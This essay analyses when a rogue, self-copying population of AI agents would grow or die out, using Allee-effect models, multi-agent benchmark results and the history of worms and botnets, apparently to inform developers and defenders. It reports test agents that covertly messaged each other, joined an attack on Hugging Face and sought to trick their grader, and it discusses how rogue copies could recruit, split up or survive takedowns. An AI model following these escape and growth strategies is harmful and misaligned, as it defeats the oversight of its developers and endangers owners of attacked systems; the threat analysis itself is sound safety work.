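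Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In 1932, Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Dennis and Kemp (2016), in *How Hives Collapse*, distinguish weak Allee effects from strong ones. Under a weak one, a small population still grows, but more slowly per head than a larger one. Under a strong one, a population below a critical size shrinks to nothing. Crawley and Tanaka applied the strong version to AI agents in October 2026.

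### A model of agents that add more agents

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, N is the number of units, where a unit is a running AI system that can help add more systems. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system. A copied set of weights doesn't count until it is running and can help add systems. A group can add units by starting new copies or by recruiting AI systems that someone else already runs.

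Time passes in rounds of average length τ, each long enough for one attempt to add units. In every round the group loses a fraction μ of its units because defenders shut them down or their money or access runs out.

Suppose the units work independently. Each makes its own attempt, succeeds with probability q, and adds κ new units on average if it succeeds. The group gains κqN units per round and loses μN, so

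τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The bracket doesn't contain N, so the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a group of five or 5,000 grows when q is above 20% and shrinks when it is below. Independent agents therefore have no critical population, and their growth exponent φ is 1.

Now suppose the units collaborate on one joint attempt per round. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new units for every unit in the group, or κN in total:

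τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The group grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. If larger groups succeed more often, a group can reach that level by getting bigger, even if its members become no more capable.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If each step offers B options, searching one step deeper takes B times as much work, and therefore B times as many units. They assume that extra depth always turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes, at a rate ρ. For a tested group of size N_ref with a success rate of p_ref, this gives

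p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

The collaboration gain β equals ρ/ln B. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A critical population exists only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the group would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

### From 16 agents to 463

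In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. The group needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4%. The threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table adds growth rates for κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, invented values consistent with the 20% requirement.

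| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 38.9% | +9.4% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

Above the threshold, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but it can never exceed κ − μ, which is 40% per round here, because no group can succeed more than 100% of the time. Long-run growth in the model is therefore exponential, not hyperbolic. The rate levels off slowly when β is this small, and the growth exponent is still about 1.3 at 10,000 agents and 1.1 at a million.

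The threshold of 463 is an illustration, and modest changes to the inputs change it a lot. Doubling β lowers it to 86, while halving β raises it to about 13,400. It would be 90 if the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, and about 2,900 if losses were a quarter higher. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim to know whether any real group of agents is near its threshold.

### Weaker teamwork and crowded channels

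The example assumes that a group's useful work is proportional to its size. Crawley and Tanaka also consider cases where agents duplicate each other's searches, share a bottleneck, or get in each other's way. The other inputs stay the same.

| How useful work changes with group size | Sizes at which the group grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Above 463 |
| In proportion to size to the power 0.72 | Above 1,714 |
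| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

Duplicated effort raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If agents could instead reuse each other's discoveries so well that useful work rose with the square of group size, the threshold would fall to 86.

Work levels off when every discovery has to pass through one coordinator or shared channel of limited capacity. The threshold then rises only to about 550, but growth beyond it is much weaker. The group's success rate cannot exceed about 23%, so with the invented values above, the group would grow by at most 1.6% per round. If β were below about 0.026, no group of any size could grow.

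If extra agents reduce the work done, the group has both a lower and an upper limit, and the best success rate is about 20.5%, barely enough for growth. Crawley and Tanaka think this case applies only when the congestion is unavoidable. A rogue AI that could switch off its surplus agents or divide them into separate groups would avoid the decline.

### A threshold and a ceiling together

To add the scarcity missing from the basic model, suppose that all available resources could support K units. Multiplying κ by the share still free gives

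τ dN/dt = N[κ(1 − N/K)p(N) − μ]

The extra factor, (1 − N/K), is the one in the logistic equation. With the main example's inputs, the group grows only while (1 − N/K)p(N) is above 0.20.

| Size of the pool (K) | Group shrinks below | Group stops growing at |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Always shrinks | – |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 462,000 |

With a pool of 100,000, a group of 300 dies out, a group of 1,000 grows with increasing returns at first, and a group of 30,000 already faces diminishing returns. With a pool of 10,000, no group can grow. The best size is about 1,085 agents, which succeed 22.3% of the time. But they already occupy 11% of the pool, and their success rate multiplied by the unoccupied share is 0.199, just under the 0.20 they need. For growth to be possible at any size, the pool must exceed about 10,300.

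Scarcity also makes defenders' efforts more effective. Without scarcity, increasing losses from 10% to 13% per round would raise the threshold from 463 to about 4,300, and a group above that size could still grow. With a pool of 100,000, the same increase would stop growth at every size.

Dennis and Kemp found this pattern in a model of honey-bee colonies. Worker bees feed the young and protect one another, so a colony below a critical size fails, while one above it grows towards an upper limit. Pesticides, mites and disease raise the critical size and lower the upper limit. If the stress is severe enough, the two meet and colonies of every size collapse.

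Laboratory yeast populations also have a lower and an upper limit. Yeast cells living on sucrose release an enzyme that breaks the sucrose into simpler sugars, most of which drift away and feed neighbouring cells. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* explains that growth per cell is highest at intermediate densities, because sparse cells can't produce enough food together and crowded cells compete for it.

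### If success brings a fixed prize

The most important assumption in Crawley and Tanaka's model is that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the size of the group. This would be realistic if the group found a flaw in a hosting company's login system that every agent could use to start new copies, but not if it broke into one server or stole one account with a spending limit.

Suppose each success adds 100 agents, no matter how many agents take part. With the same success rates and 10% losses per round, a group of 16 would grow and then level off at about 170. There would be no threshold, even though the agents would collaborate just as well as before. Dennis and Kemp get a similar result when they leave social effects out of their bee model. The queen then adds bees at a fixed rate, and a colony of any size grows towards the same limit.

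The gain from each success must grow almost in proportion to the group's size. Doubling a group of 463 raises its success rate only from 20% to 21.9%. Unless each success brings the doubled group at least 1.8 times as many new agents, it will add fewer agents per member than before.

When one agent's success does let all the others in, a threshold can arise with very little teamwork. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per round of finding a way in, and any agent that finds one opens it to the rest. If their chances are independent, 23 agents have a combined chance of just over 20%, which is enough for the group to grow. A group made up of copies of one model would probably need more agents, because copies tend to fail on the same problems.

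### If losses depend on size

A constant loss rate is also doubtful, because larger groups are more visible. If doubling the group from 463 to 926 raised losses from 10% to 11% per round, the larger group would shrink despite its higher success rate.

Larger groups may instead be safer. Cod stocks in the north-west Atlantic collapsed in the early 1990s and have recovered little since. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* (Kuparinen and Hutchings, 2014) shows that a higher death rate among the remaining adults can reverse the usual tendency of small populations to recover. Researchers had blamed seals for the extra deaths in some stocks.

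The equivalent for a rogue AI would be a security team that can remove only a certain number of copies. Suppose a group of independent copies would grow by 5% per round without takedowns, and defenders remove 20 per round whatever the group's size. A group of 200 would shrink because it gains 10 and loses 20, while a group of 1,000 would grow because it gains 50 and loses 20. The threshold is 400, where gains equal losses, even though the copies don't help each other. This seems at least as plausible a source of a threshold as teamwork, because investigators' time is limited. But if they could identify one copy and then block every similar copy automatically, their capacity would grow with the population and the threshold could disappear.

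### If some copies don't share

The model also assumes that units pool their work and share the results. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested what happens to a cooperative population when some members stop contributing. They grew ordinary yeast alongside "cheaters", cells that lack the gene for the sugar-releasing enzyme. The cheaters spent no resources on making the enzyme and ate the sugar that other cells released.

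Populations made up only of cooperators either collapsed or quickly reached a stable size, depending on how many cells they started with. Large populations that included cheaters also survived, settling at a total less than 10% below that of the pure populations, although only about 9% of their cells were cooperators. But they were much more fragile. When the researchers diluted the cultures 32,000-fold once, instead of the usual 667-fold each day, all six pure populations recovered and all six mixed ones died out.

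A group of AI agents could have a similar hidden weakness if many copies used shared tools without finding new ones. The group would then be less able to recover from a mass takedown than its headcount suggested. Copies with the same goal would gain less from free-riding than yeast cells do, but some might still contribute little because they ran on poor servers or had lost contact with the group.

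The speed of the change also mattered. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed populations survived. When they raised it in two steps, ten days apart, all six survived. If rogue agents adjusted in a similar way, a sudden crackdown would work better than a gradual one of the same final strength.

### Luck near the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka's equation follows the average outcome. In a joint attempt, the whole group succeeds or fails together, so a typical group can do much worse than the average. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a success multiplies the group by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. Five typical rounds therefore include one success and four failures, which multiply the group by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, a loss of about 8%, even though average growth is zero. To hold its size,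 a typical group needs a success rate of about 24%, which puts its threshold near 1,900 agents.

A smaller group could still reach the threshold by chance. Two successes in a row, which have about a 5% chance of happening, would take 1,000 agents to 1,960. The threshold is therefore a range of sizes over which survival becomes more likely, and the range would be narrower if each success brought a smaller jump.

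### How common thresholds are in nature

There is much stronger evidence that individuals benefit from company than that populations have critical sizes. *The Evidence for Allee Effects* (Kramer, Dennis and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 91 studies and found conclusive evidence of Allee effects in 59 animal species. Invertebrates most often had trouble finding mates at low numbers, while vertebrates were more often affected by predators. For most populations, though, the review found no evidence of a critical density.

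*Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) compared five growth models on records of 1,198 natural populations. The models with an Allee threshold fitted best for only 13 populations (1.1%). Logistic growth without a threshold fitted best most often, followed by a random walk.

These results probably understate how common thresholds are. A population below its threshold tends to disappear before anyone can count it for long, and counting errors and changes in climate can hide the pattern in those that remain. Gregory and colleagues also left weak Allee effects out of their main comparison. Across all the records, threshold models received 12% of the statistical support, so the data often did not rule them out.

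A population can benefit from being larger without having a threshold below which it shrinks. On California's Channel Islands, adult foxes survived better when more foxes shared the risk from predators. But small populations also had less competition, which seems to have allowed larger litters and helped more of the young survive. Gregory and colleagues recount that these gains offset the adult deaths, so the growth rate didn't become negative. A small rogue AI might likewise be worse at hacking than a large one but able to choose the easiest servers, so showing that bigger teams of agents hack better would not be enough to establish a threshold.

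### Which rogue AIs could start above it

If there is a threshold, scattering copies widely could backfire. *The spread of non‐native species* explains that Allee effects can slow an invasion because the few animals or plants that travel far ahead of the rest fail to establish a population. Similarly, 1,000 agents working together would be above a threshold of 463, but splitting them into ten isolated groups of 100 would put every group below it, even though the groups would be harder to find.

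If there were a threshold, defenders wouldn't have to find every copy. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* notes that a pest population pushed below its threshold could die out without further intervention. But under logistic growth with a positive starting rate, a single surviving copy could rebuild the population.

The decline could be slow, however. In the example with 10% losses, a group of 400 would take about 120 rounds to halve on average, or four months if a round lasted a day. A group of 530 would take about 130 rounds to double. For weeks, defenders might be unable to tell whether a group was shrinking or growing. The threshold could also fall in the meantime. If the agents switched to a better model and the success rate for 16 of them rose from 10% to 15%, the shrinking group of 400 would be far above the new threshold of 90.

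A rogue AI might also start out large. A single escaped copy would have to get through the sizes at which it was expected to shrink, but a group of agents that turned against its operators while already deployed could begin above the threshold. One rogue agent could also pass the threshold by recruiting thousands of others in the same company. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published tests of agent teams on hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measure how success changes with group size, and estimate the threshold again for every new model.

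## Whether AI agents gain from numbers and experience

The closest public evidence on whether larger groups of agents are better at hacking comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. On SEC-Bench Pro, which requires agents to write a working exploit for a known software flaw, one agent succeeded 71.2% of the time and a team of four 74.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The team also did better on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches (92.2% against 90.4%), and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (91.9% against 88.8%). Using four agents removed about a tenth of the failures in hacking, a fifth in web search and just over a quarter at the command line.

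### What the 16-agent tests imply for a threshold

OpenAI also tried 16 agents on the hacking and search tests, at five settings that control how long the model reasons. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their success formula to the results at each setting to estimate the collaboration gain β, which measures how fast a group's failure rate falls as it adds agents. The table shows the population threshold each estimate would imply with the other inputs unchanged from their main example, where 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need a 20% success rate to grow.

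| Reasoning effort | β, hacking | Threshold | β, web search | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.025 | 1,780 | 0.328 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.044 | 233 | 0.214 | 28 |
| High | 0.043 | 248 | 0.155 | 34 |
| Extra high | 0.027 | 1,255 | 0.157 | 34 |
| Maximum | 0.069 | 88 | 0.113 | 45 |

Estimates of the threshold from the hacking results range from 88 to 1,780 agents, a 20-fold spread for one model on one test. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and OpenAI did not report the number of trials or the margin of error. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger groups, because many other curves would pass through the same three points.

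In the web search test, the more an agent reasons on its own, the less its teammates add. In the hacking test, by contrast, teammates add the most at the maximum reasoning setting, though the gain doesn't rise steadily up to that point.

The gains in hacking may have been small partly because the extra agents did little. According to Crawley and Tanaka's fitted curves, sixteen agents together produced only about 4.5 times as much text as one agent on the hacking test, and about 7.4 times as much on the search test. A rogue AI that kept all its copies busy might get more from them, unless the agents wrote little because there was little work left to divide.

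The assumed 10% success rate matters even more than β. If setting up a new copy were as easy for GPT-5.6 Sol as SEC-Bench Pro's tasks, a single agent would succeed far more often than the required 20%, and there would be no threshold. But writing an exploit for a known flaw is only one step towards a new running copy. The formula requires success rates for the whole task at several group sizes, which nobody has published.

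### A thousand agents on one program

Researchers have tested much larger groups on ordinary programming. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents, which passed messages along a network instead of broadcasting them to everyone. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder job of rebuilding a large program from scratch in six hours, without internet access. The agents could run the original program but not read its code, and a hidden set of tests checked how closely their version matched it.

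No agent was in charge, and all received the same instructions. Each agent chose its own part of the work, told the others what it had chosen, and merged its finished code into a shared version. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On five programs, chosen as the hardest for other models in a set of 200, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents on one of the five, the document converter pandoc. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

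Returns diminished steeply, as going from one agent to 128 raised the average score by only about half, or roughly 6% for each doubling. If a rogue AI's pay were proportional to the number of tests passed, its growth exponent φ would be about 0.08. The AI would earn far more by giving each agent a different program.

For some jobs, the same scores would mean increasing returns. A customer who would pay only for a version of pandoc that passed half the tests would pay the group of 128 agents but not the single agent. Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 by the one-hour check and eight by the 90-minute check, while one agent was still below 30% after two hours. That speed might matter more than the final score to a rogue AI trying to exploit a software flaw before the software's owner fixed it.

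The larger groups had more total computing power as well as more agents. The agents also started one at a time to keep them from claiming the same work. In the largest group, the last agent started about an hour and three-quarters after the first, which may have lowered the group's score. The figure for 1,024 agents comes only from pandoc, the program on which a single agent scored well above the five-program average.

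Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives a β of about 0.026 for the five-program average and about 0.056 for the full pandoc range, both within the range for hacking. This is weak support for gains that small, because the share of tests passed is a different measure from the chance that a joint attempt succeeds.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Teams can also do worse than a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Unlike OpenAI and Zhan's group, they gave a team no more total computing power than a single agent, so each member had less.

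The results ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline, with an average of almost no change. Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could look at operations before a coordinator combined their findings. This arrangement raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

Teams did worst at crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, though only the crafting was necessary. Agents that couldn't communicate succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent.

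Kim and colleagues found that teams tended not to help once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. In a side test with up to nine agents, one older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one gained little beyond five in teams with a coordinator. Messages and rounds of discussion grew faster than the number of agents, which left each agent with less of the budget for its own reasoning.

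GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above 45% on all three of OpenAI's tests but still did better with four agents. This is most likely because OpenAI let the team use more computing, though newer models may also be better at working together. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 Nature Machine Intelligence version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and a team, rather than a universal law. In 94% of their validation cases on two of the six sets of tasks, it correctly predicted whether a team would help.

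A rogue AI that rents another processor adds computing power, as in the experiments by OpenAI and Zhan's group. When it decides how to use the processors it already has, it faces the fixed budget that Kim and colleagues studied, and it can avoid the worst results they found by letting its copies work separately. Separate work gives roughly constant returns if there are enough targets. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents with one SEC-Bench Pro task each would solve 2.8 tasks on average, compared with 0.74 if all four worked together on a single task.

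Teamwork therefore makes sense when there is only one target worth having, when a single agent would almost never succeed, or when one success benefits the whole group. Crawley and Tanaka's threshold depends on the third condition. If each success benefits only the agents that achieved it, a sensible rogue AI would often have its agents work separately, and its growth would then not depend on β.

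Other experiments suggest that AI agents are still poor at teamwork. The Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told eight models to cooperate when they lost nothing by helping, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A rogue AI's copies might share a goal more fully than these models did, but they could still misunderstand each other or edit the same file.

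The largest groups coped better than the small-team results would suggest. Kim and colleagues left open whether large groups would specialise without being told to. In the 128-agent runs, Zhan and colleagues saw agents choose reviewers with relevant experience and return to them later. Among the 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work would ask a few of them and hand it to the first that accepted. When an agent failed at a task, another with the same expertise could take over. This kind of organisation would also help a rogue AI keep working after defenders removed some of its copies.

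### Why small gains can matter on long tasks

A rise in success from 71% to 74% looks minor, but small improvements in reliability can make a large difference to a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task an agent can complete with a given chance of success s:

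H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The table applies the formula to an agent whose error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Chance of getting a step right | Improvement | Steps it can complete half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | – | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 | 0.7% |
| 99.75% | 0.25 points | 277 | 8% |
| 99.875% | 0.125 points | 554 | 29% |

Each improvement is half the size of the previous one, yet each doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Progress would appear to slow to a halt on a test of short tasks, even as the agent became useful to an employer with long jobs to fill. A rogue AI could benefit in the same way, because taking over a server, installing a model and keeping it running also takes many steps.

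However, adding agents is a slow way to get these improvements. If teamwork reduced the error rate at each step as quickly as the highest estimate for hacking (a β of 0.069), halving the error rate would take about 23,000 times as many agents. Sixteen agents would reduce it by only 17%. For an agent that starts with a 99.5% success rate at each step, that would raise the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from 0.7% to 1.6%.

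The sixteen copies could do better by working separately. If each tried the whole task and their results were independent, there would be a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. Since copies tend to fail together, the real figure would be lower. Fifteen failed break-ins might also alert the defenders, in which case one careful joint attempt could be better.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how models behave on long tasks. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked the model to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Running a model several times in parallel and combining the answers did not produce the same gains. A rogue AI attempting longer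 tasks might therefore gain more from switching to a better model than from adding copies of the one it had.

Reasoning before answering made an even bigger difference. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while its nearest competitor in the 2025 tests, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Keeping a running total is much simpler than operating a business or hiding from investigators, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a rogue AI could go without a serious mistake. An agent that can notice and fix its errors would also do better than the formula predicts.

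### How 1,200 agents pooled their discoveries

OpenAI's agents have already shown that a large group can organise itself to do what its members could not do alone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for a way to trick the program that graded their work.

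The group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached, partly because some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. An agent working only for its own score would have had little reason to take that risk. The snowball argument depends on copies sharing what they find, and these agents did so without being told to.

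They also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of those assignments. METR traced work back to that agent in nine of 30 randomly chosen cases. But the same agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and such duplication makes useful work grow more slowly than the number of agents.

Pooling also misdirected hundreds of agents by spreading a mistake that one agent could have made alone. The agents were convinced that the grader would examine how each of them had found its answer, and for more than a day most of their messages were about ways around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

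In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the group grew by recruitment. More than 50 agents joined within hours of the first message, and more arrived as OpenAI launched new batches. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the message board was much quieter by the end of the next day. The group depended on OpenAI for its members and its computing, so its growth doesn't show that it could have replaced its own losses.

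The incident also provides no estimate of β, because nobody gave the same tasks to 12 or 120 communicating agents to see how much less they would achieve. METR's three investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. The incident is good evidence that pooling produces gains, but it shows little about how fast those gains grow with the size of the group.

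### Whether agents learn from experience

A rogue AI could also improve by keeping what it learned. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that agents that explore in parallel and share a long-term memory could achieve economies of scale with no exact equivalent in human organisations.

The agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had a memory of this kind. They kept a searchable log of confirmed facts, finished work and failed ideas, and new entries reached the other agents while they were working. Their instructions described failed ideas as the most valuable entries, because they saved others from repeating them. On pandoc, two agents developed a procedure for checking and merging code. Others later adopted it, and the agents revised it after some failures. So they stored and reused a skill, at least for a few hours. But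 the researchers varied the number of agents, not the memory, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from learning.

Experience can also make an agent worse. When Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to include more mistakes, the model then made more mistakes of its own. People usually improve with practice, but these models were continuing the pattern in their earlier answers. Larger models did this too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. For a rogue AI, the danger would be a shared log containing errors stated confidently, like the OpenAI agents' belief about the grader, because every new copy would start by reading them.

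Factories provide better measurements of how long experience lasts and who benefits from it. In a 1994 study of memory chip makers, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience, the same rate as in Wright's aircraft factories. A company learned about three times as much from making an additional chip as it did when a competitor made one. Companies learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, and in most cases little of the experience carried over to the next generation of chips.

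If a third of everyone else's experience leaked to a rogue AI, it would not have to start as a beginner. In the earlier learning-curve example, a beginner's costs were 19 times those of an actor that had done the task 10,000 times. A newcomer with a third of that experience would have costs only about 40% above the experienced actor's. Competitors could also learn the rogue's tricks through leaks, so experience would snowball less than if each actor kept what it learned to itself.

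Companies also lose what they have learned. C. Lanier Benkard showed in 2000 that Lockheed needed more labour per aircraft after it cut production of its L-1011 airliner in the 1970s. He estimated that about 4% of the company's accumulated experience disappeared each month, or 39% a year. Workers hold much of a factory's knowledge in their heads, and the factory loses it when they leave.

An AI's files don't fade in the same way, but they go out of date when a bank changes its checks or a company repairs a flaw, and defenders may seize the servers that hold them. If an actor lost 4% of its useful experience each month and always did the same number of tasks, it would never have more than 25 months' worth. An actor that did twice as many tasks each month would build up twice as much experience, and its costs would be 20% lower. The benefit of an early start would therefore wear away, but a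 larger actor would keep its cost advantage.

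## How fast illicit opportunities run out

A larger actor's cost advantage helps only while there are still machines to break into and money to take. Criminals have exploited such opportunities since the early days of the internet, and researchers have measured how long they last. In some markets the opportunities ran out within hours, while in others new ones appeared, though often with more people competing for them.

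### Two worms that filled their pools

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so the history of worms is the closest thing we have to a record of a self-copying AI. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared in July 2001. It attacked web servers through a flaw in Microsoft software that security researchers had published a month earlier, but barely spread. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, explain that a bug made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, so the number of infected machines grew by a constant amount per hour instead of a constant percentage. That corresponds to a growth exponent φ of 0. Copies of an AI would waste effort in the same way if they all reasoned their way to the same target.

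A corrected version of the worm followed on July 19. At first, each infected server found about 1.8 more vulnerable servers per hour. Staniford and colleagues found that a logistic curve, fitted to the rate of attacks reaching one organisation, described the outbreak reasonably well. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, but its growth ended a few hours earlier because few vulnerable servers were left. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected over 359,000 machines that day.

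The worm became active again on August 1, but each copy found only about 0.7 new servers per hour. Its code hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired their servers and that the vulnerable pool was slightly under 40% of its July size. Because the worm tried addresses at random, these repairs slowed its spread as well as reducing the number of servers it could infect. If owners had also been cleaning infected servers after an hour on average, the July outbreak would still have grown, but the August one would have died out.

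The supply of vulnerable machines never ran out completely. Code Red came back every month, and other worms infected machines that were still vulnerable. Code Red II, an unrelated program that exploited the same flaw, slowed Code Red's spread for a while in August. In September a worm called Nimda got into machines by at least five routes, including a back door that Code Red II had installed.

Slammer, which attacked database servers in January 2003, was much faster. Moore and colleagues estimate that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all. Its growth slowed after about three minutes, partly because the copies used up the available bandwidth and obstructed each other. Many network operators blocked the traffic within an hour, but this was too late to limit the spread because nearly every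 vulnerable machine was already infected. Microsoft had released a fix the year before, but the owners of those machines hadn't installed it.

The Code Red and Slammer worms both grew roughly exponentially and then levelled off. Their percentage growth rates didn't rise with size, which is evidence against snowballing, at least for an actor that relies on one way of spreading. But both worms infected enough machines to do serious damage before levelling off, and Slammer did so before anyone could respond. A self-copying AI would probably spread more slowly than Slammer, whose program was only 376 bytes long, because a capable model takes up many gigabytes. In Palisade Research's simulation, copies doubled about every 53 minutes, which is closer to Code Red's 37 minutes than to Slammer's doubling time.

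### Botnets and a supply of new devices

A botnet is a group of infected devices that an operator controls. In August 2016, software called Mirai began to take over home routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. It infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes, but after 20 hours it had only about six times as many. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracked it for seven months and found that it first settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Restarting a device removed the infection, so Mirai had to keep infecting devices to stay at that size.

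In November, a variant exploited a flaw in another type of home router, and the number of infected devices briefly doubled to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom, a German phone company, repaired its customers' routers soon afterwards, and the number fell. By late February 2017 only about 100,000 remained. Some internet providers seem to have acted on their own, since the count on Telefónica Colombia's network dropped by 98.5%. The size of a botnet spread across hundreds of thousands of homes can still depend on whether a few companies repair or block devices in bulk.

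Mirai's creators soon had to compete for vulnerable devices. After its source code appeared on a hackers' forum at the end of September, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several operators were running their own versions. Mirai shut down competing infections on the devices it took over, including other versions of itself. The original botnet was the largest in early October, but newer ones built from the same code had displaced it by the middle of the month. A rogue AI could keep its methods secret for longer, but anyone who seized one of its servers might discover them.

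#### A pool that nobody else could reach

Kimwolf, the largest botnet of 2025, found new devices that its rivals had missed. It was an offshoot of the Aisuru botnet, which emerged in late 2024. Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which let customers send internet traffic through other people's home connections. Many of these services did not stop customers from reaching other devices in the home, including cheap television boxes with no security. CyberScoop quotes a description of these devices as "an untapped population of bots". The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in January that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices.

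Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracked the Kimwolf botnet, saw it almost double in size in a week. After a takedown of its control servers, he saw it grow from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. The takedown hadn't made the devices any harder to infect, so Kimwolf could reinfect them. A rogue AI would be in a similar position if it lost most of its copies but the machines that had hosted them stayed vulnerable.

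Closing the route worked better, though not completely. The proxy company that Kimwolf relied on fixed the flaw in December, and Synthient made the problem public on January 2. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had hijacked more than three million devices in total, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World’s Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a man on suspicion of running Kimwolf (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). A rogue AI would have no human operator to arrest, so investigators would have to find the machines or close the routes to them.

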